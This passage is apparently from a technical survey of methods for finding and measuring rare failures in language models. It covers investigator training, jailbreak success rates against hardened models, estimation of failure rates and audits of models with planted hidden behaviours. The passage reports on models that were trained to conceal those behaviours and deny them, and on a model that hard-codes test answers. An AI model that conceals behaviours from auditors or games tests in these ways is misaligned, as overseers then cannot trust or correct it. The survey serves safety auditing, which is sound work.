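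The bound needs only log-probabilities from the target, so an auditor can compute it with grey-box access. Whether the whole method is grey-box depends on how the auditor makes q. Transluce made q by supplying the beginning of the target's reasoning, without changing the weights. Burzyński and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the target to stop refusing, which requires access to the weights.

### Failures from ordinary-seeming prompts

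Transluce wanted prompts that a user might plausibly write, which rules out most of what a token search produces. According to the lab's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, investigators guided by PRBO found previously unknown behaviours in Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. PRBO bounds how strongly and how often a model shows a behaviour on the prompts the investigator writes, but not how often users write similar prompts.

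In July 2026, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues published *WeirdChat*, a larger collection of over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with more than 175,000 transcripts. They used a white-box search that evolves prompts towards a behaviour and a black-box search that generates and tests prompts in bulk. Their summary doesn't break the findings down by method, so it doesn't show which search was more productive.

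Some of the failures are serious. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user with ruinous medical bills that suicide was the only act of love towards the family, then gave a crisis line and urged the user not to act. Others are merely strange. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, was asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat and answered in Russian.

The searches also found mistakes in the judge. An early rubric for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as harmful, and Chowdhury and colleagues report that automated searches often exploit such gaps, especially when the real behaviour is hard to find. They had people label what the searches turned up, revised the rubrics where the judge disagreed, and repeated this until the two matched consistently. They then grouped similar prompts and sampled many new responses to estimate how often each behaviour appeared. Some showed up in 1% of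 responses and others almost every time. Fresh samples guard against a lucky draw during the search, though a remaining flaw in the rubric would affect them too. (Other researchers search for whole categories of request, using only the target's responses.)

### When the target almost always refuses

The simplest way to train an investigator is to reward it with the judge's score on the target's responses. This requires no access to the target's internals. Some companies train attackers by reinforcement learning on a large scale, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. But if the target refuses every early prompt, every reward is zero and the investigator has nothing to learn from.

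Burzyński and colleagues compared this direct training with PRBO and with their own method, a curriculum of models. The curriculum starts with a copy of the target fine-tuned to stop refusing. Each time the investigator's average score reaches a threshold, they weaken the effect of the fine-tuning, until the investigator is training against the original target. The reward is always the judge's score, so the curriculum uses access to the target's weights to make easier targets but never uses the target's probabilities.

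All the tests concern prohibited instructions about dangerous materials, explosives and drugs. A response counts as a success only if it meets every criterion in a strict rubric. Success rates are per attempt on the unmodified target. The targets were Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a separate investigator for each behaviour. These are the average success rates over four behaviours and three training runs:

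| Target | Curriculum | PRBO | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, without reasoning | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemma, with reasoning | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45% | 0% | 4% |

The curriculum had the highest average for all twelve combinations of target and behaviour, though its rates ranged from under 1% to 61%, and some runs on Gemma found nothing.

The choice of behaviours favoured methods that use a weakened copy. Burzyński and colleagues picked behaviours that the original target had not produced in about 5,000 attempts but the weakened copy produced readily. That is a fair test of a remedy for sparse rewards, but it excludes the cases where direct training would do best. They also tried gpt-oss-120b on the four behaviours they had chosen as hard for Gemma. On three, direct training succeeded on 86% to 91% of attempts and the curriculum on 81% to 88%. On the fourth, direct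 training never succeeded and the curriculum averaged 71%.

PRBO also failed on these four behaviours. For two of them, over 90% of the responses to its prompts met at least one of the rubric's six content criteria, but 0.1% or fewer met all six, so the result would have been very different with a more lenient judge.

In the second experiment, each investigator trained on eight behaviours at once, and the researchers tested it on 39 others. The average success rates on the held-out behaviours were:

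| Target | PRBO | Curriculum | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, without reasoning | 60.0% | 44.2% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.8% | 54.3% | 56.4% |

PRBO ranked last or nearly last in the single-behaviour runs but first when training covered several behaviours. The researchers could not fully explain why. Investigators trained on one behaviour often kept refusing to write attack prompts, while those trained on several got past this. The researchers therefore retrained PRBO on one behaviour, starting from an investigator already taught not to refuse, but only one of three runs had any success. Using four times as many prompts per step produced no successes. PRBO was also sensitive to its settings. In a search over 17 combinations of reward version, judge weight and threshold, one succeeded on about 20% of attempts, another on under 1%, and the other 15 never succeeded.

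Direct training on Gemma had almost no success in two of its three runs, and the third accounts for nearly all of the 7.0%. On gpt-oss-120b, it slightly outperformed the curriculum and came within seven points of PRBO. Even an investigator with no reinforcement learning could already elicit many of the 47 behaviours from that target. Transluce had suggested that a mixture of easy and hard behaviours can act as a natural curriculum, because learning from the easy ones makes an investigator better at the hard ones. These results fit that explanation.

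Internal access therefore seems to help when the judge's score gives the investigator almost nothing to learn from, and to help much less when some early attempts succeed. Li and colleagues found much the same with misconceptions and harmful requests. An auditor could check which situation applies by sampling a few thousand responses before building a proposal or a curriculum. The kind of access also matters, since weakened copies worked better for one hard behaviour and probabilities worked better for a varied set.

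These conclusions rest on three runs per method, one investigator model and one family of requests. The curriculum's inventors ran PRBO themselves, with a different proposal and smaller batches than Transluce had used. gpt-oss-120b was the judge, the source of the training reward and one of the targets, and other judges tended to score its responses lower. Judge models agreed with one another on 77.7% to 89.6% of verdicts, and no human experts checked whether the instructions were correct.

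### Sampling prompts from a diffusion model

Li and colleagues had to train an investigator because ordinary language models cannot easily work back from a response to a prompt. Diffusion language models can, since they don't have to write from left to right. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes a method that holds a desired response fixed and lets such a model fill in the prompt. The model has learned how prompts and responses occur together, so its samples approximately follow Bayes' rule:

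p(prompt | response) = p(prompt, response) / p(response)

This distribution has the same form as the ideal distribution for an investigator, but its probabilities come from the diffusion model. Generating the prompts requires no access to the target, not even to its text responses, so the method is a useful baseline for measuring how much an auditor gains by consulting the target.

If each sampled prompt has a chance α of working, the chance that at least one of N works is

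1 - (1 - α)^N

With α = 0.02, a hundred samples succeed 87% of the time. With α = 0.0001, they succeed 1% of the time.

The argument that α should be reasonably large assumes that the diffusion model's prompts for the chosen response follow nearly the same distribution as some reference, such as internet text. It also assumes that the target's responses are close to that reference. The second assumption is doubtful for a safety-trained target, because developers train it to depart from internet text on exactly these requests. The paper allows the reference to be the target itself, which makes the second assumption true. But then the question is whether the diffusion model writes prompts that work on the target, which only an experiment can answer.

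The experiments were favourable. This table shows the share of requests for which an attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B and on three versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks:

| Target | Diffusion sampling | Best-of-N | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Hardened with LAT | 98% | 6% | 20% |
| Hardened with circuit breakers | 100% | 77% | 8% |
| Hardened with MixAT | 88% | 2% | 1% |

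Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request. With diffusion sampling, a request counts as a success if any of its sampled prompts works, so the success rates are not comparable with the per-attempt rates in the curriculum experiments.

GCG used each target's gradients and still did far worse on the hardened versions. The defences may have made the gradients less informative without removing the failures, or they may have protected against attacks like GCG's better than against fluent prompts. Either way, the diffusion prompts exploited weaknesses that remained after hardening, and the search found them without using any information from the hardened models. However, a search that uses no information from the target cannot aim for failures unique to that target.

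## Estimates of rare failures, checked against direct counts

Researchers can use a small number of rollouts to make a guided estimate of how often a model fails on one fixed prompt, then check it by running the prompt many times and counting the failures. If the same judge labels both sets of responses, many of its mistakes affect both figures, so a large gap usually points to a problem with the estimation method. The correct value of an attack success rate is harder to establish, because the rate depends on which prompts the search chose and what its judge counted as a success.

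Counting rare failures directly takes many rollouts. Measuring a rate p with a standard error of 10% of p takes about 100/p rollouts, or 10 million for a rate of 1 in 100,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a rate of 1 in a billion would take about 10^11. Most studies use fewer rollouts and get rough estimates. For example, five failures in 50,000 rollouts give an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 4,300.

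### Amplifying the difference between two checkpoints

Developers often make a failure rare by fine-tuning, and they usually still have the checkpoint from before. Logit-difference amplification, which Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced in 2025, runs the two checkpoints side by side and exaggerates the difference between them. Let M be the earlier checkpoint and N the fine-tuned one. The amplified model gives each possible next token the log-probability

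log p_a = log p_M + a(log p_M - log p_N) - log Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting a = -1 gives back N, and a = 0 gives M. Positive values go past M in the direction away from N, so behaviour that fine-tuning suppressed should become more common than it was even in M. The amplified model needs no training, since the auditor only combines the two sets of probabilities at each token and samples from the result.

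Suppose a failure depends on a single choice between a good and a bad token, and M picks the bad one 1% of the time while N picks it 0.1% of the time. The amplified model picks it 9.3% of the time at a = 1 and 50.7% at a = 2. Studying the same failure in N would take thousands of rollouts.

The auditor needs the full next-token distributions of both checkpoints, which must share a tokenizer. This is grey-box access, but to two models. (Auditors also use logit differences to look for planted behaviours.)

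Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, used amplification to estimate the failure rate. They measured the rate at several points between a model and a less safe variant, where failures are common, and extrapolated the trend to the original model. Each point needs its own batch of labelled responses.

### Importance weighting and long responses

Another approach is to correct each amplified response individually. An auditor draws n responses from the amplified model and computes

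estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over the failures of p_N(y) / p_a(y)

If the amplified model writes a particular failure 1,000 times as often as N does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The propensity bound uses this importance weighting. The resulting estimate is right on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off.

The weights become unstable on long responses because each response's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each ratio is typically about 10% above or below 1, independently of the others, the weights are roughly log-normal. In that case, 1,000 weighted samples are as informative as about 370 equally weighted ones for 100-token responses, and 18 for 400-token responses. For 1,000-token responses the figure is below one, which means that one or two responses determine the whole estimate.

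Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (μ²/n) × [(1 - r)/r + D/r]

Here μ is the true failure rate and r is the failure rate in the amplified model. D measures how much the amplified model's mix of failures differs from the original model's. When the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, direct sampling makes the bracket 9,999. Amplifying to r = 0.5 reduces it to 1 if D is zero, but a D of 5,000 would cancel the gain.

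A single form of failure can produce a D that large if it makes up a tenth of the original model's failures but only two in a million of the amplified ones. Nearly every batch of 1,000 would miss this form and give an estimate about 10% too low, but about one batch in a thousand would contain it and give an estimate about 100 times too high.

### Amplify, locate, estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needs only one labelled batch. The running example is Qwen3-8B, an open model, fine-tuned to compare two secret tokens with a function designed not to leak information through its running time. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test instead, because that test's running time can reveal part of the secret. Two thousand rollouts of either checkpoint typically contain no failure.

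The amplification step is the formula above. The difficulty is choosing a. If it is too low, failures are still rare, and if it is too high, nearly every response fails and the curve flattens. In the example with one good and one bad token, the true rate for N is 0.10%. A straight line drawn on the logarithm of the failure rate gives these estimates:

| a | Failure rate | Slope of the log rate | Estimate for N |
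|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.29 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 9.3% | 2.10 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 50.7% | 1.14 | 1.66% |

The estimate from a = 2 is nearly 17 times too high, even though failures are easiest to observe there.

ALE finds a suitable value of a without labelling any responses. It uses token probabilities to measure the KL divergence between the amplified model and M, which is the average of log(p_a/p_M) over the amplified model's own responses. The divergence grows with a and levels off once nearly every response is a failure. If the amplified model produced only failures, in the same proportions as M does, the plateau would equal -log of M's failure rate, so a plateau of 9.2 would mean a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In practice, amplification also changes which failures appear, so ALE uses the divergence only to estimate the rough shape of the failure curve, and picks the end of the last stretch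 where the slope is nearly constant. In the running example, ALE used 128 unlabelled responses at each value of a and picked a = 4.5, the end of the same stretch (3.0 to 4.5) that the researchers had chosen by eye.

The labelled batch at a = 4.5 had 124 failures in 1,024 rollouts, or 12.1%. The same 124 failures also supply the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing responses, so the slope of its logarithm is the average, over failures, of how fast each one's log-probability changes with a:

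slope = average over failures of Σ_t [d(token t) - mean d at position t]

Here d = log p_M - log p_N, and the mean is over the tokens that the amplified model could have written at that position. The estimate for any other value b is

P(b) = P(a) × exp[(b - a) × slope]

N is 5.5 units below the labelled point, so its estimated failure rate is 0.121 × exp(-5.5 × slope). Over that distance, an error of 0.2 in the slope changes the estimate by a factor of three.

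In a later test on a longer program, the model had to write a function that converts a YAML file without letting a malicious file run code. At a = 0.61, 90 of 1,024 responses failed, and the published estimates imply a slope of about 4.3. The estimated failure rate for the fine-tuned model is therefore 0.088 × exp(-1.61 × 4.3), or about 8.6 in 100,000. A direct count found 5 failures in 50,000 responses, or 10 in 100,000.

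### How close the estimates came

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts on 41 targets, where a target is one checkpoint's failure rate on one prompt. Twenty-nine were short expressions like the token comparison, and 12 were function bodies from CWEval, a public set of coding tasks with security tests. ALE came within a factor of three of the direct count on 37 of the 41, at rates down to a few in 100,000. A typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.4. Each labelled batch had 1,024 rollouts, and the unlabelled scan usually took more than that. When the researchers used 1,024 labels per target for direct sampling instead, they found no failures on 30 of 49 short-expression targets.

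The 41 exclude one more pair of checkpoints because an ALE rule rejected its amplified batch, which had 698 failures in 1,024. Extrapolating from that batch would have overestimated the two rates by factors of about 11 and 71. The researchers added that rule after they had the direct counts for this pair. The 41 also include only targets with at least five failures in the direct count, so the rarest failures the researchers tried are under-represented.

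The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the choice of a. When the researchers moved the labelled batch one unit higher on 35 targets, only 6 estimates stayed within a factor of three. Moving it two units lower left 29 within that range, though four targets then had no estimate. All the tests used versions of Qwen3-8B, fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

### Real failures and failures created by amplification

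Amplification can produce failures that the real model, N, would essentially never write, and reweighting makes them count for very little. Suppose two failing responses each make up 1% of the amplified model's output, and N gives one a probability of 1 in a million and the other 1 in 10^20. The first adds one in a million to the estimated failure rate, and the second adds practically nothing. Reweighting uses the ratio of N's probability to the amplified model's, not N's probability alone, because the exact wording of any long response is very unlikely.

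ALE's main estimate has no such filter. It counts every failure in the amplified batch equally, so failures that amplification created affect both the rate and the slope. ALE therefore also reports a reweighted estimate from the same batch as a cross-check.

Reweighting cannot account for a failure that never appears in the batch. Reichherzer and colleagues afterward measured coverage, the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared under amplification. For seven of the 12 function-body targets, the table gives the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect agreement.

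| Target | Failures in direct count | Coverage | ALE | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, fine-tuned | 21 in 175,104 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| YAML, training step 8 | 5 in 50,000 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 11 |
| YAML, training step 9 | 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| Web token errors | 23 in 20,480 | 0.61 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| Encryption, earlier checkpoint | 20 in 5,120 | 0.90 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
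| Key size | 18 in 200,192 | 0.94 | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| Search patterns | 29 in 150,016 | 0.97 | 1.88 | 1.08 |

Reweighting is the better method when coverage is high but is unreliable when coverage is low, and an auditor without a direct count cannot tell which case applies. On the fine-tuned encryption model, the reweighted estimate was about 77 times too low, yet its 95% interval ran only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. The interval reflects the spread among the failures in the batch, so it does not account for failures the batch missed.

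ALE's success on that target was partly luck. The same straight line was five times too high for the earlier checkpoint, which is closer to the labelled batch, but nearly right for the fine-tuned checkpoint, which is further away. The real curve must therefore bend between them.

Reweighting does not correct the judge's errors either. In the YAML task, every failure in the direct counts at steps 8 and 9 used the safe loading function. Those programs failed the benchmark's security test because they didn't handle an error, which doesn't show that a malicious file could run code. Amplification probably produced mostly the unsafe function, since the fine-tuning had trained the model only on the tokens for the safe one. If so, the estimate and the direct count agree closely at step 8 but measure different kinds of failure. For unsafe loading alone, ALE's estimate implies about four cases in the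 50,000 rollouts at step 8, but the direct count found none. At step 9, where ALE's estimate was least accurate, it implies about one in 100,000, which is compatible with seeing none.

### Other ways to make failures common

The method Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* requires the target's weights but not an earlier checkpoint. They compute the average difference in activations between safe and unsafe examples, add it to the target's activations while the target writes, and then reweight the responses.

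Two adjustments make the importance weights more stable. The first mixes some of the original model's probabilities into each step, so that any response the original model could write remains possible. The second switches back to the original model after the first few tokens. This makes the ratios for all later tokens exactly 1, so those tokens add no instability. The settings are chosen using a labelled pilot.

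Their direct counts show that testing one response per prompt can miss many failures. On 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% when it always chose its most likely token. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it complied at least once with 74%. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 steered samples generally matched those from the 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

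The comparison is weak for the rarest failures. One failure in 10,000 samples is compatible with rates from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the direct count, where an overestimate could go unnoticed. The method gives some much lower estimates, such as 5 in 10^12 for Phi-4 on a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. An estimate that low could mean that the model almost never complies, or that the steered model never wrote the kind of compliance that matters.

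Such estimates can still guide a search. The researchers had another model rephrase the request 25 ways, and the highest estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. When they sampled responses directly, using the rephrasings with the highest estimates, harmful responses appeared sooner.

Reichherzer and colleagues combined the labelled pilot from this approach with amplification instead of steering. On short expressions, this combination was more accurate than ALE, with a typical error of 1.19 versus 1.36, but it used about four times as many labels. Its errors varied more on function bodies.

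**Iterative unalignment** trains a copy of the target to fail. Yang and colleagues adjust the copy's weights to raise a surrogate objective, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty increases when the importance weights become too uneven. The method is white-box, but unlike activation steering, it needs no examples of the failure.

Tests of the method covered 319 events in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with rates down to about 1 in a billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in the response. An accurate reference rate for these events doesn't require brute-force sampling, because every ordinary rollout gives the token's probability at each position. Summing these probabilities up to the token's first appearance gives an unbiased estimate of the rate, even if the token never appears.

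For 60 GPT-2 events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, estimates from 128 samples had an average 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. The method first needed 38,400 training samples for each event. Even with that training, it used over 800 times less computation than direct sampling on a group of events near the middle of that range. The training isn't worthwhile for common events. For three ordinary words in a given order, which occurred at a rate of 2.6 in 1,000, the method used about 59 times as much computation as direct sampling.

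These events are much simpler than most safety failures. The surrogate was the log-probability of the token itself, and few real failures have such a direct surrogate. Yang's team also warn that well-behaved weights in a sample cannot prove that the copy covers every way of failing.

**Markov chain sampling** starts from one response and keeps editing it. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut a response at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. The rule for accepting makes the chain sample from

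p_λ(y) = p(y) × exp(-λ × score(y)) / Z

so different values of λ favour high or low scores. They combine chains with several values of λ to estimate how rare each score is. Their tests measured how hard a small story-writing model's text is to read. When Yang and colleagues ran the method on their token events, with somewhat more computation than their own method used, it found nothing at rates below about 1 in 100,000. Each new response shares its beginning with the last one, so a chain has trouble reaching an isolated kind of failure.

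**Weighted ensembles** sample only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy the promising ones and drop some of the others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look promising, each with a weight of 0.001. Replacing them with 500 copies of weight 0.00002 keeps their total weight at 0.01. The final estimate is the sum of the failures' weights, and it is right on average no matter how poorly the promising responses are chosen.

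A bad guess can still make the estimate less accurate. On one prompt with a toxic-story rate of 1.24 in 100,000, grouping partial responses by their toxicity score so far took more samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy. Grouping them by hidden activations at first, and by the score later, took about half as many. For the best versions, averages over 40 runs came within 1% to 4% of the direct count, but this overstates their precision because the count rests on about 13 failures and single runs had a standard deviation larger than the rate. Activation steering had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000 on the same prompt, while direct sampling with the same budget would have had about 2.9.

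Weighted ensembles give more accurate estimates than steered samples when the definition of failure changes. Liu's team lowered the toxicity threshold on another prompt, which raised the true failure rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000, and reused the old samples to estimate the new rate. The best weighted ensembles estimated 28.5, while the steered samples gave 12.1 because the team had tuned the steering to find the original, more severe failures.

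### Estimates over inputs

All the estimates so far hold the prompt fixed and ask how often a random response fails. Users send different prompts, so the overall rate is an average:

overall rate = Σ p(prompt) × p(failure | prompt)

If a typical prompt fails once in a million responses, but one prompt in a thousand fails 1% of the time, the overall failure rate is about 11 in a million. About 10 of those 11 failures come from the unusual prompts.

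Wu and Hilton study a model that always writes its most likely token, so only the input varies. They estimate how often a random input makes the model write a particular unwanted token. Importance sampling favors inputs that make that token likely, then reweights them to correct for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the logits from random inputs and extends its tail. They found that both methods beat random sampling and that importance sampling was usually the better of the two.

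For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces the token, so it estimates the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the original comparison handled zeros by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates, but an auditor would not have those probabilities. They also found that the main extrapolation method tends to overestimate. It scored better than their own, less biased method when they penalised underestimates heavily, and usually worse when they penalised errors in both directions about equally. An auditor worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

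A black-box search can also estimate rates over inputs if the failure is a matter of degree. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RARETRAP and uses it to look for very long or repetitive responses. The method turns random numbers into 40-token prompts and sends 1,000 of them to the target. It keeps the 10% that produced the longest responses, then varies them to get 1,000 prompts whose responses all pass that cut-off. It repeats this until enough responses reach the length that counts as a failure.

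For OLMo-3-7B, the cut-offs were 479 then 992 tokens, and 38.5% of the third set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.385%. The estimate took 2,800 responses. The same number of direct samples would have contained about 11 failures, so RARETRAP saved little sampling here. It is more useful for rarer failures, such as those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, which have an estimated rate of 3.35 in 10,000.

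Eshra and colleagues' estimates of failure rates, averaged over five runs, agreed with direct sampling in all four settings they checked. The estimates describe the artificial prompts, and the researchers say these rates should not be read as rates in real use. Changing the model that converts numbers into prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

Jones and colleagues use a small set of prompts to forecast how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set is to draw out the behaviour. They estimate this probability for each prompt in the small set and track how the highest one grows with the number of prompts. Its negative logarithm follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000, the negative logarithm falls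 by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Another fall of a third takes it to 6.1, which gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for 10,000 prompts.

In tests on dangerous information, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the measured value. These tests extrapolated from sets as small as 900 prompts to as many as 90,000. Angell and colleagues combined a similar forecast with their own estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests to predict the worst failure rate among the rest, and the predictions were close.

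Both tests drew the small and large sets from the same source. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) studies cases where a rare group of high-risk inputs is usually missing from the small set but almost certain to appear in deployment. When the group is missing, the trend doesn't reflect it, so a forecast can be badly wrong. Fine-tuning the model to make its failures easier to forecast made the forecasts substantially more accurate in two such settings, one with adversarial prompts and one with a simple grid-based game, without making the model worse at its main task.

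## Audits of models with planted failures

Direct counts can check an estimate of how often an already defined failure occurs, but they can't reveal which failures an audit missed. In ordinary red-teaming, nobody knows how many failures there are. Researchers get around this by planting a failure. They train a model to behave badly in a known way, give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and check the auditor's answer. They can repeat this with different tools to measure how often each one leads to the right answer.

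### From human teams to auditing agents

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a blind auditing game. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four research teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to compare tools, and each team can play only once because it then knows the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill.

Later that year, Anthropic gave the same game to an investigator agent, a language model that decides which tools to use and what to try next. Many copies of an agent can start from the same state, so researchers can run it with and without a tool and compare the average results. The agent solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search over the target model's training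 data mattered most for winning, but outside auditors rarely have the training data. Anthropic also developed the agent on the same game it used for testing, so both rates may overstate the agent's ability.

Of two other agents, one wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looked for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted ones, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to confirm them.

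A fair test of auditing needs clean models as well as sabotaged ones, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a planted failure. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither clean one. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their objective, which made them easier to catch than a model that hides it.

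### How AuditBench plants and hides a behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 target models in *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user in every conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model gives nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic, and another leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

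The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on transcripts of conversations in which another model displayed the behaviour as instructed. They trained the other half on synthetic documents, about 40,000 per behaviour, describing a fictional model called PRISM-4 that behaves this way, and then used the system prompt to tell these models that they were PRISM-4.

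Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. Transcript-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document-trained models on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained every model against confessing, using one of two methods. The milder method is supervised fine-tuning on conversations with the confessions edited out. The stronger method, KTO, also uses the confessions as examples of what not to write, and it cut the confession rates to about 1% and 2% respectively. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

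The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. In every configuration it could chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. A model judge counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target model.

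Training a model to have a planted behaviour can also give it unintended ones. A bug in the KTO data had taught some models to end their replies by inventing the user's next message, which happened in about a fifth of the sampled audit transcripts. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. The success rate for chat alone was about 37% in their first summary and 35.5% in the rerun.

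### Which tools helped

The most successful tools all worked through text. Text completion removes the chat format and has the target continue a raw passage. User sampling has the target write the user's message instead of the reply. Prefilling supplies the first words of the reply. In the stronger versions of these tools, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns the results to the agent.

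| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a prompt generator | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a prompt generator | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a prompt generator | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three without a generator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an existing auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 58.0% average combines very different results for document-trained and transcript-trained models. Text completion with a generator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% of runs on those with KTO, which implies an average of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. A model that learned its behaviour from documents will probably reveal more when it continues a document, so much of the tool's success may come from how the researchers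 planted the behaviour. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did 2.1 percentage points better.

All five white-box tools used activations. Two steered the target, one towards honesty and the other towards the sort of reply that a revealing prefill produces. The other three turned activations into something an agent could read. Sparse autoencoders split them into labelled features, the logit lens converts them into likely tokens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained for the task, describe them in words.

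On document-trained models with the milder training, the average success rate was 46.9% with a white-box tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On transcript-trained models with the same training, the two rates were within a percentage point. With KTO, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on transcript-trained ones.

Individual behaviours could turn out very differently. One model criticises AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. In the document-trained version with milder training, chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8 and activation oracles in 14. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, and the agent then asked about it. Even here, text completion and prefilling with generators each succeeded in 15 runs. (This was one of six behaviours that the researchers used when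 tuning the tools.)

No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the target write user messages, a method called user sampling, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim in a conversation and saw the replies change. With a generator, user sampling identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the milder document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the milder transcript-trained version.

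### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. They ran the tool on a target model and had a model judge decide whether the output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not make the agent more successful, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Text completion with a generator reliably exposed some of the document-trained behaviours, but on those same behaviours, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. The generator does better because it writes varied prompts that the agent doesn't write itself.

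Tools can also distract the agent. With Petri's summaries, it identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty did more damage, because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have and the agents followed up these false confessions as leads.

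Even good evidence doesn't always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. Its autoencoder features included the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which is closely related to the failure, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

The judge in the test for strong evidence knew the planted behaviour, and knowing it makes clues much easier to recognise, so some of the gap may reflect hindsight. Some of it may also be specific to Haiku 4.5, since a stronger agent might make better use of the same output.

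### Limits of the comparison

AuditBench didn't test the guided searches that earlier sections describe. None of its tools used gradients or logits to generate the next test, and none trained an investigator on the target's log-probabilities. Its results therefore can't show whether such a search would beat a prompt generator.

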